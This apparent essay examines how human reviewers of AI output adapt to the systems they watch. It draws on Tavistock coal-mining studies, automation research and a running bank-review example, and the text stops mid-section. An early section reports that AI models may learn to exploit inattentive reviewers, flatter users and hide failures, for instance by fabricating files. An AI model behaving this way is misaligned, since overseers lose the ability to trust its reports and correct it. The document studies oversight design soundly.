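# Do human overseers adapt to AI systems, or do the systems adapt to oversight?

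## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Human oversight is the assigned task of watching an AI system and intervening when its behaviour or output is wrong. Companies, hospitals, public agencies and AI laboratories rely on it as a safeguard, and European Union law requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk. Overseers include radiologists who check scans that software has already marked and programmers who approve the commands of a coding agent, an AI program that carries out software tasks in many steps. An overseer may have no effect on what the system does, and much depends on how the employer has organised the work.

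Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft replies to customer complaints. A reviewer works through a queue of these drafts one at a time. The screen shows the complaint, the draft, a category the model chose (such as fees or fraud), and approve and reject buttons. Clicking either button brings up the next draft.

### Two directions of adaptation

After a few months the reviewer may have adapted to the model in speed, standards and categories. In the first week they read each complaint before looking at the draft. Now they read the draft first and glance at the complaint only if something looks odd, because the queue is long. They approve curt replies they would once have rejected, because most of the drafts are curt. A customer whose overdraft fee resulted from fraud gets a letter about fees, because the model filed the complaint under fees and the reviewer no longer considers other categories.

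The system can also adapt to its overseer. Suppose the reviewer's rejections, each with a line of explanation, go to a team that looks for patterns in them, rewrites the model's instructions and retrains it. The model's replies then gradually come to match the reviewer's idea of a good reply. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish two layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, someone uses the accumulated record to recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. A reviewer whose work never reaches the systemic layer can protect thirty customers a day by rejecting thirty bad drafts and still see the same mistakes the next day.

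One complication is that a system can adapt to its reviewers by learning what they fail to notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by users' behaviour, including how often users disapprove. An alert reviewer reads a plan closely and withholds approval if something is wrong, but a tired one may approve anything that reads fluently. If the developer counts both kinds of approval as success, training favours whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These outputs make close reading less likely, so the next round of approvals is a less reliable guide to quality than the last.

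Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed system. As indirect support, they cite findings that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal failures, for instance by fabricating files. Still, the loop needs very little to start, because the feedback that carries a reviewer's corrections to the model also carries the reviewer's lapses. An organisation that wants human judgment to shape the model therefore also needs to know how good that judgment was.

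### Sociotechnical systems

The choice between fitting people to a machine and designing both together is much older than AI. Eric Trist and colleagues at the Tavistock Institute in London developed the idea of a sociotechnical system from studies of British coal mines that began in 1949. The term means a workplace seen as people and technology that depend on each other, so that nobody can design either well without considering the other. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that engineers of the period followed the rule of designing whatever organisation the technology seemed to require. Employers then tried to make up for the burden on workers with better terms of employment and, later, better "human relations".

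The alternative was joint optimisation, which meant designing the technology and the organisation of work together instead of fitting the work to the machine. Trist credits the formulation to a colleague, Fred Emery. According to this argument, equipment follows the laws of natural science while a group of workers has its own purposes, and neither can turn an input into an output without the other. Improving either one by its own measure alone therefore makes the whole perform worse than it could. In the bank, a model that doubles the number of drafts per hour is an improvement by most technical measures, but with the same staff it also halves the time available to read each draft.

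Joint optimisation has a mixed record as a design goal. In *Socio-Technical Design*, a sympathetic review of some fifty years of the movement, Mumford reports that many companies tried to restructure along these lines in the 1970s, but few of the efforts had any long-term success. The idea has since come back with AI. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, applies it to the division of work between people and AI systems, and warns against leaving people with only marginal tasks.

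Trist described the old approach as treating the worker as an extension of the machine. One form of this is machine pacing, in which the machine sets how fast cases arrive and how long the worker may spend on each. The moving assembly line is the classic example, and a review queue can work the same way.

Another form is rubber-stamping, which means routinely approving a system's output without forming a judgment on it. It is easy to confuse with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, because both end in an approval. But a reviewer with automation bias may have examined the case closely and still deferred to the system, while a rubber-stamper has not really examined it. More time per case might therefore reduce rubber-stamping without reducing deference. To reduce deference, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers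 record their own view before they see the system's, so that its answer does not anchor theirs. Reviewers can also rely on the system too little. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that research on older forms of automation has long dealt with a trade-off between automation bias and operators doing everything themselves. If a reviewer rewrote every letter from scratch, the bank would have little reason to run the model.

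### In the loop and on the loop

"A human in the loop" is the usual shorthand for oversight, but people use it for two quite different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by what happens when the person does nothing. If the bank's system sends no reply until the reviewer clicks approve, the reviewer is in the loop. The process can't produce a result without them, and Baum and Laux call such a person a gate. If the system sends each reply after thirty seconds unless the reviewer stops it, the reviewer is on the loop, even though their screen might look almost identical. They are outside the normal chain of events but can block or change its output, and Baum and Laux call such a person a switch.

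A person on the loop does not have to work in real time. Baum and Laux include someone who reads the logs once a week and adjusts the system's future behaviour, and someone who sets limits in advance on what the system may do and revises them with experience.

Baum and Laux disagree that a gate gives the stronger protection just because nothing gets past it without a human decision. They define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared for the role and is in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. This definition doesn't require the overseer to be indispensable to the process. A bank reviewer who approves every draft letter unread is indispensable, because no letter goes out without the reviewer's click, but customers receive the same letters they would have received if the bank had removed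 the approval button.

Someone on the loop who watches attentively all day and finds nothing to stop also changes no letters. Baum and Laux still treat the watching as a large part of effective oversight, because this person would have stopped a defective letter. They judge oversight by what would have happened to a bad output. This is a useful criterion because an employer can check it by experiment.

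Baum and Laux would say that a careful gatekeeper, who reads every draft and rejects the bad ones, holds two conflicting roles. The gatekeeper oversees the system but is also a component of the operation, because the work needs their click to continue, and so they may lose critical distance from it. When one person must fill both roles, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent person who reviews patterns across many cases, and designing the interface to show where the reviewer's judgment departs from an independent benchmark. Whether to call the gatekeeper an overseer is partly a question of definition. Their taxonomy is conceptual and does not establish that people on the loop catch more errors, and they point out that this position demands sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part.

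Baum and Laux also distinguish jobs in which the overseer could in principle reach the same judgment independently from jobs in which the overseer has come to think in the system's terms, like the reviewer who has stopped thinking outside the model's categories. Their example is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has absorbed its picture of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override the system, but does so with ideas that come partly from it. Formal power to intervene does not protect against this kind of adaptation, because the person using that power does not experience the adaptation as deference.

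### The arithmetic of pace

Whether a reviewer has time to form a judgment is partly a matter of division:

seconds per case = 3600 × reviewers ÷ cases per hour

With 4 reviewers and 1,200 cases an hour, each case gets at most 12 seconds on average, and less once breaks, slow screens and questions to colleagues are counted. The same formula gives the number of reviewers needed for a chosen standard of care. If a proper reading takes one minute, 1,200 cases an hour need 20 reviewers. Four reviewers can properly read 240 cases an hour, or one in five.

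Averages of this kind overstate the time available for each approval, because rejecting a case usually takes longer than approving it. If a rejection takes two minutes because the reviewer has to write down a reason, it uses up the time for ten cases, and a team that rejects 3% of the queue has less than nine seconds left for each approval. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the factors that undermine oversight. A fixed queue puts much the same pressure on reviewers even if management sets no target.

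One way to reduce the time pressure on reviewers is to have software do the first round of checking. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors already do most of the review of AI research and development work and escalate potential issues to people. This gives people more time per case unless the number of flags surges, but some of the problems the monitor misses may never reach a person. For example, if a monitor flags 90% of the bad items and reviewers catch 80% of those, together they catch 72%.

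### Override rates and seeded errors

The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reject or change, is perhaps the easiest thing to measure about them. It is not a reliable sign of how attentive they are, because reviewers with a rate near zero may be checking carefully and reviewers with a moderate rate may not be.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how well people tell a signal from noise. In those terms a reviewer has two rates that can vary separately. The detection rate, d, is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer catches. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If p is the share of all outputs that are bad, and reviewers can only approve or reject, then

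rejection rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are bad, so that p = 3%. Three very different reviewers can all end up rejecting 3% of them:

| Reviewer | Bad outputs caught, of 30 | Good outputs rejected, of 970 | Rejection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect (d = 1, f = 0) | 30 | 0 | 3% |
| Nearly useless (d = 0.1, f ≈ 2.8%) | 3 | 27 | 3% |
| Rejects 3% at random, unread | about 1 | about 29 | 3% |

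Approval rates in this range occur in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts.

Changes in the rejection rate over time are also hard to interpret. If a team has been catching every error and its rejection rate falls from 3% to 1.5% in a year, the system may have halved its errors, or the reviewers may have started to miss half of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review time as well. If people spend less time per case while approving at the same rate, or spend no more time on complicated cases than on simple ones, they are probably paying less attention. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean desirable oversight either, and calls for qualitative review of cases alongside the figures.

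Seeded errors can distinguish the reviewers in the table. These are known bad items placed among real items to measure whether reviewers catch them, and the share a reviewer catches is a direct estimate of d. Ten would be enough to distinguish the perfect reviewer, who catches all ten, from the nearly useless one, who catches about one. Finer distinctions require more, because even with 100 seeded errors and a true detection rate of 85%, the estimate can easily be seven points too high or too low.

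An employer who also has an expert re-examine a sample of the rejections can work out the remaining quantities. Let c be the share of rejections that the expert finds correct. The correct rejections are the bad outputs that reviewers caught, so p·d = c × rejection rate, and p = c × rejection rate ÷ d. For the nearly useless reviewer, c is 0.1 and d is 0.1, which gives p = 3%. The employer could not have learned from the rejection rate alone that the model gets 3% of its letters wrong and that nine out of ten of those go out to customers.

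All of this assumes that the seeded errors resemble real ones and that reviewers cannot tell which errors are seeded. The first assumption is harder to meet, because nobody can seed a kind of error that nobody has thought of. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues for measuring detection from end to end, including the failures of the AI monitor, but items that enter the queue after the monitor can only test the people. Mitchell and colleagues favour seeding but caution that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge individual performance, and that measures tend to become less useful once people try to score well on them.

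### Four questions to ask of every case

A detection rate is evidence of how well reviewers do, but it doesn't show why. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues say that effective oversight depends on what overseers can know, what they can cause to happen, their self-control and their intentions. Combined with the older concern about how employers divide up work, this suggests four questions to ask wherever people review what an AI system does.

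1. Who sets the pace? The number of seconds per case matters, and so does who may change it. A reviewer who can hold back a doubtful case without falling behind is in a different position from one with the same average time and no such freedom.

2. How much of the task does the reviewer see? Someone who sees a draft letter but not the customer's account can check its tone and little else. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. Herrmann asks for complete tasks, which run from preparation and planning through to execution and control.

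3. What authority does the reviewer have? A reject button is only part of the answer. Gaube and colleagues also count the skill and willingness to intervene, and whether an intervention is affordable in effort, time and money. A reviewer who must justify every rejection to a supervisor, and no approval, has less authority than the screen suggests.

4. Do corrections change the system? In a closed loop, reviewers' interventions change the system and the reviewers can see that they did. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, argue that where this is missing, a better interface cannot make up for it. And where approvals also go into training, the answer has to cover who checks that the reviewers were awake when they gave them.

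## Coal miners on two kinds of longwall face

In the 1950s two neighbouring pits in the Durham coalfield worked the same seam with the same kind of cutting machinery. At one pit each man had a single task, while at the other the men decided among themselves who would do which of the same set of jobs. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute measured the results at both, and their figures became important early evidence for joint optimisation.

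### From hand-got coal to the three-shift cycle

Before mechanisation, miners dug coal by hand in small teams. Each team worked its own short face, did every job in the cycle and largely managed itself. The mechanised longwall put many more men on one long face, with cutting machines and conveyor belts.

In Durham a longwall unit, called a panel, had two faces of 80 yards each, on either side of a main tunnel. Taking one strip of coal off them required three shifts:

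1. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electrical machines. Scufflers cleared out the cut, and a driller prepared the coal for the explosives that broke it from the face.
2. Fillers shovelled the loose coal onto a conveyor and propped up the roof as they went. Hewers with pneumatic picks took out the coal at the head of the main tunnel.
3. Pullers moved the conveyors and the steel roof supports forward, while stonemen enlarged and extended the tunnels.

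The panel was supposed to complete this cycle every day. The pit wound coal up the shaft at fixed times and wound none at night, so a shift that fell behind could not carry on until it had finished. Each job also depended on how the previous shift had left the face. If the fillers left coal behind, the pullers could not start until someone had shovelled it away.

In a 1951 article, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute, described how this method affected the men. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about the article, they argued that hand-got work had created strong bonds because the men did everything together, side by side. On the longwall the men worked far apart and on different shifts, and no team saw the whole task. Efficiency rose, but morale suffered, and groups fought and blamed one another.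 Managers could not watch the whole operation either, so collieries added layers of supervision.

Trist later recalled that output was not rising in step with mechanisation, absence averaged 20%, and men were leaving for the factories. None of this proves that the organisation of work was at fault, since factory jobs had attractions of their own. To find out, the researchers needed to see the same machinery used with work organised differently.

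### What the Haighmoor miners recovered

Bamforth found a first example at the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. Better roof control had made it possible to mine a new seam there, the Haighmoor, with shorter faces. The area general manager devised the technical scheme, and the men, with their union's support, proposed how to staff it. They formed groups that exchanged roles and shifts and needed very little supervision. The groups still used machinery, but the men told the researchers that they had adapted practices from before mechanisation, when a small group took responsibility for the entire cycle.

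Trist and Bamforth called this responsible autonomy, meaning that a group has the authority to organise its own work and is responsible for the whole result. A group of cuttermen who could choose their own methods but answered only for the yards they cut would not have responsible autonomy, because they would not be responsible for the coal.

Trist remembered low absence, few accidents and high productivity at Haighmoor but gave no figures. The regional board of the National Coal Board, which ran the nationalised industry, objected that autonomous groups might succeed on short faces but would not be feasible on longwalls, the usual layout. The objection deserved a test, but the board refused to let the research continue.

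### Thirty-eight men on fourteen paynotes

A test was possible in Durham because some groups there were already running ordinary longwalls by themselves, a system known locally as composite working. *Alternative Work Organizations*, in which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised their account of research published in 1963, compares one composite face with one conventional face. The researchers chose the two most extreme forms of organisation they had come across.

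The conventional panel had 38 men in 14 groups. Each group was responsible for one main task in one part of the panel and had its own paynote, the sheet listing its members' earnings. The composite panel had 41 men on a single paynote, and they divided the pay equally. They were jointly responsible for all the work and rotated between tasks, shifts and workmates using their own system. A shift that finished early went straight on to the next job in the cycle. On the conventional face that was impossible, because the next job belonged to another group.

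| | Conventional face | Composite face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 38 | 41 |
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks each man worked at, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Face time spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | 0.5% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles lagging at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

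The conventional face ran for 12 weeks before it lost a cut (a day's strip of coal), and in that time it usually needed extra men to finish the cycle. The composite face ran for 65 weeks without losing a cut and never needed extra men. Men on the conventional face missed 4.3% of shifts without giving a reason, compared with 0.4% on the composite face, which was the largest proportional gap among the types of absence. Absence after accidents was 6.8% on the conventional face and 3.2% on the composite face.

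The output figures need more care. The composite face produced 5.3 tons for each man's shift and the conventional face 3.5, a difference of 51%. But the composite face had 26 inches of coal to work and the conventional face only 21, and the conventional face also had a worse haulage system for taking the coal away. The researchers therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency:

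composite: 5.3 ÷ 5.6 = 95%

conventional: 3.5 ÷ 4.5 = 78%

On this basis the composite face did about 22% better (95 ÷ 78), so the adjustment removes more than half of the raw difference. Without the allowance for haulage, the conventional face reached only 67% of its potential. Trist and colleagues thought this figure also had some merit, since haulage was poor partly because managers kept moving maintenance men to faces that had fallen behind. The 78% figure is more cautious, but it still depends on how well the researchers estimated each face's potential.

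### Made work

The most useful finding for other workplaces is that most of the conventional face's lost time went to work that one group had created for another. The face lost 32% of its time, with 25 percentage points going to this work and only 7 coming from unavoidable causes.

Management paid the cuttermen by the yard, so they cared little about leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. It paid the fillers by the ton, so they gave little thought to whether their roof supports would get in the pullers' way. The pullers left old supports lying in the track of the cutting machine. The fillers also left an average of 11% of the coal on the face, and clearing it made up 43% of the pullers' additional work. In all, the pullers spent 62% of their time on things other than their own part of the cycle, compared with 8% for the stonemen, whose work hardly depended on anyone else's.

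Trist and colleagues called this pattern the institution of made work. One group's shortcuts created extra work for another group, which did not object because management paid for it. The 14 groups were competing for the same wage budget, but open competition would have damaged their solidarity against management. Made work let each group gain without an open quarrel, and the researchers thought the men were largely unaware that they were colluding.

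Much of the burden fell on the deputies, the first line of management. On the conventional panel, they spent their days arguing with each group over what needed doing and what it was worth. That panel's pay involved 170 items in one quarter, while the composite panel's involved seven because its agreement included an allowance for odd jobs. The composite panel's deputies had time to look after safety and plan ahead, and the colliery manager remarked, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." Several of these deputies felt at first that their jobs had vanished.

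Managers of the conventional seam did not know they had a problem. They had recommended the seam to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation. Over the years they had come to see its output as natural, and nobody had measured how much of the work was clearing up after someone else. When the researchers presented their results, the managers at first dismissed them as a special case because several faces were near the end of their lives. Some months later the researchers visited the newer faces, which the managers had high hopes for. The fillers there were still leaving coal behind, though less of it and less often.

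### What one pair of faces can establish

Trist and colleagues conceded that they had compared one conventional face with one composite face, and that the better conventional faces would outperform the weaker composite ones. They claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not necessarily its size. That seems about right, though even the direction could have more than one explanation.

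Pay is the most obvious other explanation for the difference. The composite men had a guaranteed minimum and could earn up to 42% of their potential pay from the output of the whole panel, so they lost money if anyone held up the cycle. On the conventional face, each group earned more by looking after its own task. The two pits may also have differed in ways unrelated to either panel. Absence among face workers at the composite pit averaged 12%. The composite panel's rate was about 4 points lower than that average and 12 points lower than the rate on the conventional face next door. Some of the pit's other face workers may also have worked on composite faces, which would make the pit average an imperfect baseline too.

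The second comparison dealt with several of these problems. It compared the composite panel from the first study, No. 2, with its neighbour in the same pit, No. 1. The two panels had identical seam conditions, the same technology and the same pay agreement. The men had similar qualifications and, in both panels, had chosen their own workmates. But the men of No. 1 had drifted into each keeping largely to one main task and one place, while the men of No. 2 rotated systematically.

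No. 2 Panel consistently extracted 2 to 3% more of the available coal than No. 1 Panel, or 20 to 30 tons more a week. Its absence rate was 8%, compared with 10% on No. 1. The difference widened in the last five months or so, when the coal became thinner and the men had to shift more coal and stone in less time. The fillers were then handling 17.5 tons each per shift. One-day absences doubled on No. 1 Panel but hardly changed on No. 2.

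The researchers traced this to how each team dealt with delays. On No. 1 Panel every shift tried to make up all the lost time it had inherited, on top of its own work, before handing over to the next. On No. 2 the men had worked all the shifts and knew what each could manage, so they spread the catching up over two or three shifts. They also moved between work groups at least twice as often, which kept the heaviest work from falling on the same men every day. In the worst conditions they restricted some of this movement and kept the most experienced men in the crucial positions.

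This comparison is better evidence for rotation than the first, but the effect on output is small. It also suggests that rotation was not the main reason for the gap between the conventional and composite faces, because No. 1 Panel had little rotation and still went more than 15 months before losing a cycle. Like No. 2, it had the single paynote, joint responsibility, men with several skills each, and the habit of going on to the next task. The researchers could not say how much each contributed, because neither comparison varied them separately. Like the first, this comparison covered only one pair of teams, and each had chosen its own way of working, so some unmeasured difference between the men might account for part of the result.

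### Kelly's explanation

The strongest challenge to the sociotechnical reading came from outside the movement. In *Job redesign*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Kelly (1979) compared three theories of how to improve jobs, including the sociotechnical one, with scientific management, the older approach they were meant to replace. In scientific management, which is associated with Frederick Taylor, managers divide work into small tasks and prescribe how to do them. Kelly argued that for most employees, job redesign improved performance through pay, control, better methods and the elimination of labour, rather than through greater job satisfaction, which was the usual explanation. Redesign also had significant drawbacks for workers, who worked harder and in some cases lost their jobs.

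Much of the Durham evidence fits this account. Output pay was a large part of the composite agreement. The men moved more coal per shift, and one of the three overmen, the officials who ran each shift, was no longer needed. Management had planned for the two composite panels to produce half the pit's output with a fifth of its face workers. In the last phase the men worked considerably harder for a bonus that depended on the volume of coal, although much of what they shovelled was stone.

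Pay also played a large part in the collapse of a similar scheme in the East Midlands. Trist recounts that groups of 20 to 25 multiskilled men did all the work of a highly productive new mining system, and every man received the same day wage. Then the union negotiated special rates for the men who operated new equipment, and management introduced bonuses for various classes of worker. The groups broke up, and within a year or two the conventional system had returned.

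Two observations are harder to explain by pay and effort alone. No. 2 Panel coped better than No. 1 under the same pay agreement. Absence was also lower under composite working, though one would expect it to be higher if the system had simply driven the men harder. The lower absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 40 others on a man's paynote may press him to turn up when he is unwell. Allsop and Wray found in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that the autonomy of groups in British mines survived changes to the payment system as well as new technologies. The men lost it only when full automation arrived, with surveillance systems that let managers see exactly how the work was going.

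A sociotechnical theorist could also reply that pay was never a rival explanation. Fred Emery's 1959 model of a workplace, which Trist summarises, lists methods of payment as part of the social system, alongside roles and supervision. On this view, a shared paynote is one of the things designers should get right through joint optimisation. This answers the charge that the theory overlooked pay, but not Kelly's point about mechanism, which matters to anyone copying the design. An employer who introduced rotation but kept 14 competing paynotes would have little reason to expect the Durham results.

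### Why other employers did not copy the design

The Durham researchers sent the Coal Board a report in 1958. According to Trist, the Board did not dispute the results but had other priorities. It was closing uneconomic pits as the country switched to oil, and it needed the union's cooperation for a national agreement on mechanised coal-getting. The union's national executive never replied. Quite a few other pits had composite agreements in the mid-1950s, but managers and unions regarded them only as wage settlements.

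Trist explained the earlier setbacks partly in psychoanalytic terms, as envious attacks on the people who had come up with something good. A plainer explanation in the same account is that the regional board that stopped the Haighmoor research was tightening managerial control to speed up mechanisation, and feared that autonomous groups would reduce its power. Even at the composite pit, negotiations between management and union took a year, and Trist and colleagues thought the talks might easily have broken down without support from higher management.

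The best-known attempt outside mining began in 1953 at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, which employed 9,000 people. A.K. Rice of the Tavistock Institute mentioned, through an interpreter, the idea of making a group of workers responsible for a group of looms. The workers in the automatic weaving shed came back the next day with their own scheme. The results surpassed expectations, and the company later extended the method to its non-automatic sheds.

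Other mills in the city did not adopt the group method. In 1976 the leader of the textile union told Trist that the other owners did not want to share power. Within the Calico Mills, the non-automatic sheds gradually went back to conventional working after years of using the method. Training lapsed, new middle managers arrived who knew little about the original change, and senior managers turned to marketing and diversification. The automatic sheds kept both the group method and their high performance.

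A 1970s experiment at the Rushton mine in the United States failed to spread for a different reason. One section of the mine switched to autonomous groups, and Trist, who took part in the research and so had a stake in the outcome, reported gains in both productivity and safety. He noted that Paul Goodman had evaluated the project independently in 1979 but did not say what Goodman found.

The trouble began with a second autonomous section, whose members earned the top rate. Experienced miners were expected to fill it, but some withdrew their bids at the last moment to stay with a foreman, who then left them, and a few inexperienced recruits got the places. This broke no seniority rules, but men elsewhere in the mine resented newcomers earning the top rate, and the issue split the union. The attempt to extend the new organisation to the whole mine failed. Trist concluded that isolating an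 experimental group, as a classical research design requires, can prevent the rest of the workplace from accepting the results.

Trist's research centre at the University of Pennsylvania studied a very large organisation that had set up 90 work teams over ten years, and found that only two still existed. Layoffs in the recession of the mid-1970s had broken up some. Many others had faded out after the manager who started them left, even when they were economically successful.

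### From coal to review work

By 1981 Trist had a list of principles for designing work, drawn largely from Emery and from Louis Davis, an American specialist in job design. Several of them also apply to people who review what an AI system does. The right-hand column below applies them to the bank from the previous section, where a reviewer checks a model's draft replies to complaints.

| Principle | On the composite face | For the bank's reviewers |
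| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimum variety of tasks | Men rotated among several main tasks and all three shifts | Reviewers alternate between the queue and other work, such as investigating complaints about letters already sent |
| Tasks that add up to something like a whole job | One group answered for the full cycle | The same person sees the complaint, the customer's account, the draft and what happened afterwards |
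| Scope to set standards, with feedback on results | The team regulated the cycle and could see how far it had got | Reviewers help define a bad draft and learn how many seeded errors they caught |
| Some of the preparatory work | Each shift left the face ready for the next | Reviewers help write the model's instructions and its list of categories |
| Interlocking jobs where stress is high | The team shared out the heaviest work | A reviewer can hand a hard case to a colleague or hold it over |

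The last row is also relevant to machine pacing. The men of No. 2 Panel could not change when the pit wound coal, but they could choose how quickly to recover from a delay. A review team that must clear its queue every hour is in much the same position as No. 1 Panel. If it had until the end of the next day, it would have no more time per case on average, but one difficult hour would do less damage.

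Made work has an equivalent in offices. Suppose the bank judges the team that runs the model by how many drafts it produces, the reviewers by how many they clear, and the complaints department by how fast it closes disputes. The first team has little reason to fix a recurring mistake if the reviewers will catch it. The reviewers lose little by letting it through, since the customer's second complaint goes to someone else. All three teams can meet their targets while the bank sends out bad letters. To find this out, the bank would have to trace where its repeat complaints came from, much as the Tavistock researchers recorded what the pullers did with their shifts.

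The miners' shared paynote would be harder to apply to the bank's letters. It worked in the mine because the output was coal, and everyone could see whether the face was clear. A bad letter that a reviewer has approved looks just like a good one. If the bank paid the model's developers and its reviewers a joint bonus for letters sent, they would all earn more when the reviewers approved letters without checking them, and, unlike in the mine, the next shift would not see the mistakes.

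There is a hint of this problem in the mining record. The composite bonus depended on the volume of coal extracted. Separating the coal carefully from the stone would have put the daily cycle at risk, and as the seam got worse, the teams sent up more and more stone with the coal. The worsening seam probably caused most of this, but the figures for completing the cycle held up for much longer than the figures for coal quality.

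An overseer also needs some distance from the operation. Composite working succeeded by giving everyone the same interest in keeping the cycle moving, but people who check an AI system must sometimes stop it, which sets back colleagues who want it to run. Baum and Laux had this worry about a gatekeeper who is also a component of the process. Rotating reviewers doesn't create this problem, but merging them with the team that runs the model might, unless someone outside both groups kept testing what they let through.

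The miners also had much more control than the bank's reviewers over what went wrong. Trist explains the success of autonomous groups by their control over "key variances", the variations that significantly affect the quantity, quality or cost of the work. Most of the trouble on the conventional face came from the men's own methods, so a group could get rid of it by changing them. At the bank, the most important variance is the model's error rate. The model makes its errors before a draft reaches the queue, so reviewers cannot lower the rate just by reorganising their own work.

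The chemical plants and power stations that Tavistock researchers studied around 1960 may be a closer parallel to AI oversight than the coal face. Trist wrote that the worker there was now outside the technology, and that the job was to monitor, interpret and adjust it so that a complex process stayed in a steady state. That description would fit many people who now oversee AI systems, except that they don't adjust the system. A plant operator who noticed a temperature drifting could act on it, and researchers later tested on robot lines how much difference it makes when operators have the authority to correct faults themselves.

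## Robot operators and baggage screeners

Someone who oversees an automatic process has to notice when it goes wrong and then fix it. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers studied factory operators who gained the authority to fix problems themselves. Much of what psychologists know about noticing problems comes from airport security, where almost every bag a screener looks at is harmless.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

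Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why automation can make the human part of an industrial process harder, drawing mainly on process plants and aircraft cockpits.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable. This designer automates as much as possible and leaves operators the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. In practice, operators monitor the system when it is running normally and take over in abnormal conditions.

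Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can smoothly move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners make the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only been watching the automatic controls may perform like a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual.

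Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, which a classroom can't really replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. This was a prediction of deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that maintained it. Researchers have since measured such a loss in endoscopists who work with AI.

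Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over within seconds has only a little information to act on.

Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Psychologists call this the vigilance decline. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

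If the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator can't check those decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, using the same judgment the company thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That is probably too strong for AI, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. A bank reviewer may write more slowly than the model and still see at once that a letter refunds the wrong fee.

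Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so the training should teach general strategies. Machines should also fail obviously, because automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. If people have to follow a machine's decisions in detail, the machine should make them at a speed and by methods that people can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. All of this costs money, and the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

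### Letting operators correct faults

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. She explained this partly by saying that the job is tolerable if operators know they can take over, but is otherwise "very boring but very responsible".

Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, compared two ways of organising work on computer-controlled assembly machines. Under specialist control, the more common arrangement, operators ran and monitored the machines, and engineers or other specialists dealt with problems. Under operator control, the operators handled most problems themselves. The researchers tested the effect of this extra work by following a group of operators whose jobs changed from specialist control to operator control.

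Downtime fell after the change, especially on high-variance systems, where more goes wrong. The operators also found the work more satisfying and felt less pressure, even though they had more responsibility.

The difference between machines makes sense because operators whose machine stops several times a shift have many chances to use their authority and learn from doing so. When a machine stops only once a month, it hardly matters who restarts it. This fits Trist's view that the composite mining teams succeeded by controlling key variances.

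Downtime can fall for two quite different reasons:

downtime = number of stoppages × average length of a stoppage

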